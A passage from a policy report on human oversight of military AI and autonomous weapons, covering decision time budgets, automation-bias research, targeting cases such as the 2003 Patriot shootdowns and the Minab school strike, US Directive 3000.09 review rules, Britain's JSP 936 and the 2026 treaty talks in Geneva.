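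Hegseth's complaint about delay has some merit, because a year-long test is of little use for software that changes every fortnight. GAO had proposed a different remedy in December 2025. Under its 13 recommendations, testers would join when a programme chooses its purchasing strategy, testing would run in repeated short rounds with the help of digital models, and users would give feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to make formal agreements with users. This kind of testing suits AI systems well, but it continues for as long as the software changes, so an office that has lost half of its staff will struggle to oversee it.

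## Giving the human supervisor a workable role

When testing falls short, more depends on the officer who approves a strike or can stop one. US officials insist that such a person always exists. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defence Secretary Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reports. Congress cannot easily check this. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked the detail to know whether a person approves every strike.

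Even if the officials are right, approval protects people only if the person approving has time to notice a mistake, evidence that would reveal it, and freedom to refuse. A commentator quoted by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) welcomes a plan in Congress to write Directive 3000.09 into law, but fears that without ways to hold people accountable, the law may preserve only "the appearance of human control".

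### The time budget

The *time budget* is the number of seconds left for a human decision after detection, processing and the weapon's flight have taken their share. For a defender facing an approaching target, it is

*B* = *D* ÷ *v* − *p* − *f*

*D* is the distance from the point where sensors detect the target to the last point where shooting it down still helps. *v* is the closing speed, *p* the time the system takes to track the target and display it, and *f* the flight time of the defending weapon. If each decision takes a person *s* seconds, one person can handle *B* ÷ *s* targets, rounded down.

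Suppose a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away and must hit it at least 2 kilometres out. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers those 18 kilometres in 60 seconds. If processing takes 8 seconds and the interceptor flies for 12, the officer has 40 seconds to decide. At 15 seconds per decision, that is enough time for two missiles but not for a third arriving with them. If the missile is twice as fast, the officer has only 10 seconds, which is too short for even one decision. Doubling the speed cuts the officer's time by three-quarters because processing and the interceptor's flight still take 20 seconds.

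A workload that looks safe on average can still have unsafe peaks. If missiles arrive at random, one every 40 seconds on average, three or more will arrive in about 8 percent of 40-second periods. An enemy can cause such a peak in every attack by launching the missiles together.

Where a system acts on a countdown, the countdown limits the time the supervisor has for review. In the counter-battery system's two-minute mode, an officer who needs forty seconds to check the map for each launch point can check only three, so a fourth goes unchecked. The figure for *s* should include the time needed for the check that could change the officer's decision, not just the time it takes to press a button.

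Planned strikes seldom have a physical deadline, so the time available for each target depends on how many people the force assigns and how many targets it wants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army unit that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. With twenty people, the unit matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. For the same number of targets, the unit therefore has about a hundredth of the staff time to spend on each one. That may be harmless if software has taken over the clerical work, but not if staff had used the lost hours to compare targets with recent photographs.

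### Why people miss errors they have time to catch

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of *commission*) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of *omission*). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick observed both errors in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flying task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

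More accurate software can make reviewers more likely to overlook its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer catches eight of the ten. An improved version gets only one wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, has only a 30% chance of catching it. The improvement is worth having, because wrongful strikes fall from two to an average of 0.7. But the reviewer now prevents an average of 0.3 wrongful strikes instead of eight, so a force would be wrong to keep counting on review as a strong second safeguard.

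Alertness also fades over time. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Supervising an automatic gun is a similar task, except that the supervisor may wait months for a signal.

Skill fades more slowly, and its loss is harder to see. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases. An analyst who has spent a year confirming the software's labels may no longer be able to tell a rocket launcher from a crane lorry without them.

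How much this matters depends on what the system does when the supervisor does nothing. Suppose an officer is distracted a fifth of the time and otherwise catches nine wrong targets in ten. If the system waits for approval, it attacks 8 percent of the wrong targets. If it fires unless the officer vetoes, it also attacks the wrong targets that appear while the officer is distracted, which raises the share to 28 percent. But waiting for approval leaves a fifth of the real targets unanswered, because of the same distraction.

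A veto may also weaken an officer's sense of responsibility. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. An officer who lets the countdown run on a wrongful strike may therefore feel less responsible than one who approves it.

### Experiments with military advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment, which dates from 2022 and tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst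 recommended an answer after participants gave their own, and they could switch. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

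The curve fits their theory, but it measures switching, which is the right choice when the advice is correct. Many respondents may also have been guessing, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds and tossing a coin would average 2.5. A trained analyst, unlike someone who cannot do the task alone, has something to lose by taking advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and differences between the groups are adjusted for, the estimates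 are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. They call this *algorithm aversion*, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice. The figure is probably too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include those in which people already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

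The study does not establish that training caused the cadets' better result. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis neither AI background nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice. Military training could explain the difference, but so could the selection of cadets or the effort they made. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

The test probably understates the danger in one respect, because people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting display usually shows the software's label at once. The test also left out errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues call their result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other recent work they cite on US service members examines attitudes, and finds that they trust AI but are cautious about its use and oversight.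 Little is known about how experienced officers perform after reviewing hundreds of real recommendations.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing three aircrew. These are the best established of the operational cases because official investigators had access to the crews and equipment. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in automated tracking and in the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, combined with an organisational habit of relying on automatic settings.

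The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The person in charge could have refused to fire, but had little time to question the classification and little practice at doing so. Automation bias was not the only cause, because even a sceptical crew would have received no signal that the aircraft was friendly.

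### Reports of seconds-long checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Citing unnamed intelligence officers, they wrote that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew it was wrong in about a tenth of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using the system in this way and said that analysts examined targets independently.

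If the report is accurate, the check would have caught almost no errors, because nearly all the people wrongly marked would also have been men. The number of names did not make such a limited check necessary either. At ten minutes each, 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which twenty officers could work through in eight weeks.

Kahn and colleagues dispute this account. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they judge that the seconds-long checks were probably misreported and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so their objection weakens the account but does not refute it. If they are right, the main fault lay in a mandate that allowed too much doubt, and slower reviewers applying the same threshold would have approved many of the same strikes.

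### The cases raised in Washington in 2026

A congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 dealt with newer cases. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions made with AI, and links the warning to the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

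Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that the strike took place on 28 February and that Iran says it killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. It is fairly well established that the United States was responsible. Common Dreams cites a *New York Times* report that Pentagon investigators had reached this preliminary conclusion and attributed the strike to a targeting mistake.

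AI's role is much less certain. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls it unclear, but also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed "human error in wartime". Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it.

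The outdated map would have misled a human analyst as easily as a program, so the mistake did not require AI. If software did compile the list, it may have passed the error on faster and left less time to find it. An attentive officer who compared the list with the same map would still have approved the target. A recent image or a local source could have stopped the strike if someone had been assigned to check it. "Human error" and a failure in the use of AI can therefore both be true explanations.

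The commission's record also includes a report that an AI-guided drone killed three Ukrainians. Whether AI was responsible depends on who or what selected the victims. If a Russian operator picked them and the software only steered the drone, better supervision of the software would not have saved them.

### Remedies for each class

The person's job differs from class to class, so the most useful remedies do too.

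| Class | The person's job | Remedies to put first |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Use the advice in forming a judgement | Record a judgement before seeing the program's; do some work without it |
| Operator-approved | Accept or reject each target | A cap on targets per hour; evidence from a separate source; refusal as easy as approval |
| Operator-supervised | Watch, and stop the system if necessary | A cap on weapons per supervisor; short watches; frequent stop drills |
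| Unsupervised | Judge the mandate before launch | A reviewer outside the planning team; practice at refusing a launch |
| Any class, with an open-ended task | Judge a whole plan | A display of the combined result, such as the trucks left at each hospital |

*Workload limits* follow from the time budget. A force can base the cap on the time its slower operators need and decide beforehand what happens to the excess, for instance by sending it to a second officer or letting the system drop unanswered requests. The case for a cap rests mostly on this arithmetic, and the nine-country study adds limited support. Its harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points, but some also hid a feature that people needed, so relying on the adviser was partly sensible.

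*Independent evidence* must come from a different source than the software's evidence, and preferably from a different date. For a fixed target, the approval button could stay disabled until the officer opens an image taken within the past week. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. This remedy has the best support of the five, and the Minab strike suggests the harm that can result without it.

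Interface design can help or do harm. According to the research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A red box marked "0.95" encourages the supervisor to agree. A better display might first show the unmarked image with the age of each data source beside it, then the strongest evidence against the software's label. Nobody has shown publicly that this layout reduces wrongful strikes, so a force should test it with planted errors before relying on it.

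Labels about testing need particular care. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was "extensively" tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong by chance, so the label was no guide to whether it was right. A screen that calls software "tested" should therefore name the trial conditions, so that officers don't trust it in fog because it did well in clear weather.

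*Training* should cover the system's own failures. A short general course on AI could backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a moderate background in AI rely on it most. The British findings on the Patriot crew suggest that operators specifically need practice with false alarms. Training for operators who supervise must also include regular work by hand, or they will lack the skill to take over.

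*Rehearsed refusal* means exercises in which some proposed targets are wrong and should be rejected. In 2008, Elin Bahner and two colleagues exposed some trainees to rare failures of an automated aid for a simulated industrial process. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than others did, although the exposure did not eliminate the risk of accepting wrong advice. This was a laboratory study, and refusing the advice had no consequences for the trainees. In a headquarters, an officer who rejects a target may have to explain to a general why it got away. Commanders therefore have to protect officers whose reasonable refusals turn out to be wrong, and record approvals as carefully as refusals.

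For an unsupervised system, the person who needs this practice is the one who signs the mandate.

### When human review makes things worse

People also reject correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. The US Navy's investigation differs slightly. It found that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending warplane. In both accounts, the system had the correct information, but the crew acted on a mistaken judgement.

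A reviewer can also be wrong in the other direction and turn down real targets. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects or answers too late. With *W* again the harm from a wrongful attack and *M* the harm from letting a real target go, review reduces the expected harm only if

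*q* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *r* × *M*

Suppose 1 percent of proposals are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those but also loses 5 percent of the correct ones. For a parked enemy vehicle, with *W* at 10 and *M* at 1, the left side is 0.08 and the right side is about 0.05, so review helps slightly. For a missile approaching a crowded ship, with *M* at 200, the right side is 9.9, and requiring review would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

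ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper that calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous weapons, concedes that there is a serious case for them. AI processes information faster than any human team, and a force that observes, decides and acts sooner than its enemy gains an advantage. Each human check reduces that advantage by slowing the force down.

The argument is strongest for urgent defence. It is also reasonable when the target is a mobile rocket launcher that will drive off within minutes, although a force could assign more reviewers instead.

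Time pressure is a weak argument against human review of fixed targets. The building in Minab had been a school for years, and staff could have checked it at any time before the war began. A surprise attack may require hundreds of strikes within an hour, but planners compile much of the target list well beforehand, when a day's delay does little harm. If officers review fixed targets then, and check for recent changes before launch, they also have more time for mobile targets once the fighting has started.

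## Obtaining approval to develop, field and use the system

An officer supervising a weapon in operation cannot find out whether engineers ever tested its stop button under jamming. Someone with the power to reject the weapon has to make such checks before it reaches a unit. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials do this for some autonomous weapons under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09.

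### Which weapons need senior review

An official first checks whether the Department of Defense directive applies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems that are not weapons. An agent that plans a brigade's fuel supply is therefore outside the directive. So is an agent that shuts down a city's power grid through a cyberattack, even though the shutdown could kill more people than many missiles would.

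The official then checks whether the weapon is exempt from the review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that intercept urgent or massed attacks on occupied bases, ships or vehicles, as long as they fire only at materiel (equipment). A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by jamming a radar. Any other autonomous weapon needs the review unless an earlier approval already covers it.

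| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans fuel deliveries | No | It is not a weapon |
| Homing missile fired at a flotilla that an officer selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence against materiel |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers near the hull | Yes | It targets people |
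| Jammer that chooses which radars to block | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Counter-battery system that fires after a countdown | Yes | It attacks the enemy gun and does not intercept the shells |
| Six loitering munitions beyond radio contact | Yes | They select targets and nobody can stop them |

The counter-battery entry is debatable. The exemption covers only "local defense to intercept" an attack, and a howitzer that shells a launch point fifteen kilometres away does not intercept one. An army could still claim that destroying the enemy gun is defensive because it stops the rest of the barrage. The ten-second mode would not qualify even if that claim were accepted, because nobody can stop it in time. A programme that is unsure can ask the Pentagon's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice.

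An exempt weapon still has to pass its tests and a legal review. Purchasing officials should also record why it is exempt, before development and again before it enters service. An investigator can later compare that record with what crews did.

### Why use and target count as well as autonomy

Under these rules, a ship's gun that gives its supervisor a few seconds to intervene is exempt from the review, while an offensive loitering munition that gives its supervisor four minutes is not. This makes sense only if factors other than autonomy matter, and here the conditions on the gun make up for the short time. The attack must be urgent, so people may die if the crew waits. The gun must be used for local defence, which keeps it in an area that its crew is already watching. It may target only materiel, so its software does not have to recognise a surrender.

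Limiting the exemption to materiel targets protects people less than it seems to, because equipment often has people inside. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could qualify, even though Patriots shot down two crewed friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, and the Patriots hit those aircraft by mistake.

The 2023 revision also widened the exemptions, and Breaking Defense reported that the one for uncrewed vehicles was new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the outlet that this exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". A robot dog that carries supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them. The wording supports this concern, because supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship are exempt only against urgent or massed attacks,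 while the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. Since losing a robot does less harm than losing a crew, the stricter condition ought to apply to the robot.

The revision also exempted defensive weapons located away from the base they protect. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon may keep firing if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. That reading is doubtful because the directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop even when it fails, and it counts a lost link as a cause of failure. A weapon that keeps selecting targets after its only supervisor has lost contact does not meet this definition, so it should go to senior review.

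### What the officials check, and when

The review happens twice, before *formal development* and again before *fielding*. Formal development begins when a programme has finished maturing its technology and starts to engineer a product. At the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon at either review. The working group, which includes lawyers, testers and military planners, supports them.

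Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if the weapon is a prototype. Engineers can try an experimental munition on a test range without the review, but the Pentagon needs the review before sending even ten prototypes to a war.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Training, doctrine and displays have demonstrated that they can |
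| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits commanders intend, or else breaks off or asks | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failure and interference | The design reduces both | Protections are in place, and monitoring can detect changes that might cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials | Trials have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
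| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and displays they can readily understand |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | The intended use is consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Officials mostly judge designs and plans before development, and they judge results before fielding. This order makes sense because refusing a weapon is much cheaper before anyone has built it. But only the review before fielding covers monitoring, when the equipment it needs is hard to add. Officials should require a monitoring plan at the first review.

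The directive does not require senior officials to approve each operation. Commanders must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval, and they must go through the review before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. The exemption for an automatic anti-missile gun, for example, would not cover a base commander using it to fire at lorries on a nearby road. Within those limits, the mission mandate serves as approval to use the weapon, so the commander who signs it should know what the senior officials assumed and the conditions in which the weapon was tested, such as open desert.

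### The waiver and the review's record

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. The waiver covers only the senior review; the duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it are in other parts of the directive and still apply. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

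Very little is known about how often officials have used the review. In 2019, seven years after it began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. In January 2023 the Pentagon told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. Congress has since ordered yearly reports to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but no count of completed reviews appears to have become public.

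Breaking Defense suggested two explanations for why no weapon had gone through the review: either no proposed weapon had the features that require it, or those that did had received waivers. The most advanced projects were also still experiments in early 2023. Designers may also have kept a person in charge of choosing targets partly to avoid the review, in which case it influenced weapons that never went through it. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which explanation is right. The lack of any public case in which the review delayed a weapon also weakens the complaint that it holds up urgently needed ones.

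The 2023 revision of the directive aimed to make the process easier to follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that the old version had not made clear whom to contact or how to start. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected that the directive "facilitates" such weapons and is not a policy of self-restraint. Both descriptions are accurate. The directive bans no weapon, and a clear procedure can help a programme get approval as well as help officials refuse it.

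### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so any changes are not publicly known. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but it does not have to tell the public.

The memorandum supports two kinds of revision. The White House orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and complains that earlier administrations imposed undue bureaucracy. It also demands rigorous testing and AI that is reliable and controllable. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the testing language as a sign of caution compared with the administration's earlier policy. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, and the kind of revision that follows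 depends largely on whether the Pentagon counts that review as an unnecessary barrier.

The memorandum's definition of controllability could tighten the rules, because it requires that people be able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do that for a munition beyond radio contact, so a strict reading would rule out unsupervised weapons that use AI. The Pentagon will probably read the definition more loosely and count limits set before launch as a form of control, but a revised directive should state which reading applies.

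In a letter his office (2026) published a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego argued that weaker reviews would endanger American troops as well as civilians. Autonomous weapons might fire on friendly forces, and an ally might withdraw the right to use its bases or airspace after an accident on its territory. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by feeding false data to a hastily fielded weapon. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and whether it briefs allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

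The argument about bases is the strongest part of the letter because it should also persuade readers who care mainly about military strength. It also gives reviewers something useful to check, since the January 2023 list covers risks to non-targets but not how an accident would affect relations with the host country. The argument does not show that the revised directive will weaken the reviews, which nobody outside the Pentagon could know in June.

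### The case for fielding weapons faster

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also kills people. The White House says that competitors are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. Drones have also been flying over American bases. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defence Secretary Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates these defences. Completed legal reviews also go through the task force's lawyer before reaching the Pentagon's general counsel.

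Recording delays is a good idea, because otherwise the harm they cause may go unnoticed. But an official who knows that every refusal will go on record, while a careless approval may not, has a reason to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by using the same file to record approvals that led to a wrongful or accidental engagement.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes and whether the country is at war. Suppose a weapon would save two soldiers a month in a current war, one such weapon in ten has a flaw that would kill forty people, and a review finds half of these flaws. The review then saves two lives on average. If it takes three months, six soldiers die who would have been saved, and the review does more harm than good. If officials examine the evidence while trials are still running and add only two weeks, one soldier dies because of the delay, and the review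 is worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that reviewing earlier is often better than not reviewing. In peacetime, when the weapon is not yet saving anyone, the case for skipping the review is much weaker.

### A new command and a bill in Congress

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations. It would also have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the army, navy and air force use to build up their own forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Creating the command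 requires legislation, but the organisers write that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

A single headquarters that both acquires drones and fights with them could correct faults quickly, because complaints from the front would go straight to the people who can order a repair. But it would also have a strong interest in getting its own weapons approved. Combatant commands must follow the 2023 directive, but it makes the military departments, special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for senior review. If the new command gets its own buying powers, the revision should assign these duties to it by name and leave approval with officials outside it.

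Congress may also put part of the directive into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (2026), a bill on human judgement in autonomous weapons, the day before the president signed NSPM-11. A week later the Senate Armed Services Committee added an amendment by Kelly to its annual defence bill, which it sent to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes the draft as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the committee's summary, the defence bill would also permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

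Kelly's amendment would probably have less effect than Oyer and O'Shaughnessy suggest when they write that it would effectively override the president's order by keeping people involved in the kill chain. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement, in the directive's sense, can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A law that repeated only this standard would stop the Pentagon from abandoning it, but would leave the exemptions, the waiver and the choice of approvers open to revision.

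Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House proposal would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. These would cover the target-ranking programs that the directive mostly leaves out. The final law's content was still open to lobbying in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

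### National legal reviews and Britain's JSP 936

The legal review, unlike the senior review, covers only whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons since 1974, and the directive requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Senior officials can still reject a weapon that passes the legal review. The six munitions in the valley, for example, may be lawful over an evacuated range even if they fail half the time, but senior officials could reject them as unreliable.

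Countries organise these reviews differently. In the United States, lawyers in the armed services conduct most of them. In Britain, the reviewers are military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre for concepts and doctrine. Sweden, which began its reviews in 1974, uses a delegation of lawyers, doctors and weapons engineers. This mix suits autonomous weapons, because a lawyer alone can hardly judge whether a trial of recognition software supports the claim that it can distinguish an ambulance. Many parties to the protocol have no known standing procedure, and those that have one rarely publish their findings, so outsiders cannot compare how strict the reviews are.

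Autonomous weapons are also harder to review by this method. A reviewer can test the wound a new rifle bullet causes and reach a conclusion that lasts for decades, but the lawfulness of a munition that picks its own targets depends on its software version, its mandate and where it is used. A useful review therefore has to state conditions, such as "lawful over open desert with version 4", and its conclusion has to lapse when one of them changes.

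In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The policy applies to defence AI in general, including office and logistics software as well as weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for whether it follows the principles. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

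| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Britain's JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | Defence AI, armed or not |
| What leads to a higher level of approval | The weapon's autonomy, use and type of target | The assessed ethical risk |
| The agent that plans fuel deliveries | Outside it | Covered |
| An automatic ship's gun without AI | Covered, but usually exempt from senior review | Outside it |

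JSP 936 suits advisory systems and open-ended agents better than the American questions do, because these systems can do serious harm without being weapons. Its weak point is the risk assessment, because a team that wants its project to succeed helps to decide how risky it is. The American questions leave less room for this bias, though a programme can still describe a weapon's intended use to its own advantage. The two approaches work well together, because an armed force could send every weapon that selects its own targets to senior officials and use a risk assessment for all other AI.

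### The proposal to ban some weapons and regulate the rest

A national authority can approve a weapon that other states consider intolerable. Many states therefore want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons outright and set limits on the rest. The difficulty is deciding which weapons to ban.

The most cautious version of a ban covers only weapons that nobody could use within the existing law of war. It is the easiest to agree on but adds little, because using such weapons is already illegal. The ICRC would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. At talks in early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems and those that do not allow adequate human control.

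In a 2022 working paper, China offered a much narrower definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. Such a weapon has five features: it is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. China calls other autonomous weapons acceptable if they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with the law of war.

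If a weapon must have all five features, China's ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. For example, a munition might search a desert for soldiers, attack them without human approval, and shut down after an hour. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people. Under the most cautious version, it is legal if its users can show that it spares the wounded and those who surrender. It falls outside China's ban because it does not learn, but it also does not fit China's description of an acceptable weapon because nobody can suspend it. The paper leaves such cases unresolved.

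States have made more progress on the general definition. The provisional text of the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. This wording could cover command software that picks targets for separate drones, the case CSIS wants the American directive to cover.

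### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Before the November 2026 review conference in Geneva, a treaty mandate seemed within reach. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peru's ambassador proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, where a majority is enough to pass one. JURIST reported that, by the middle of the conference, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

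However, the conference needed consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the final night. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a binding agreement. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Prohibitions and restrictions are the two tiers, so the experts' mandate does not commit them to either.

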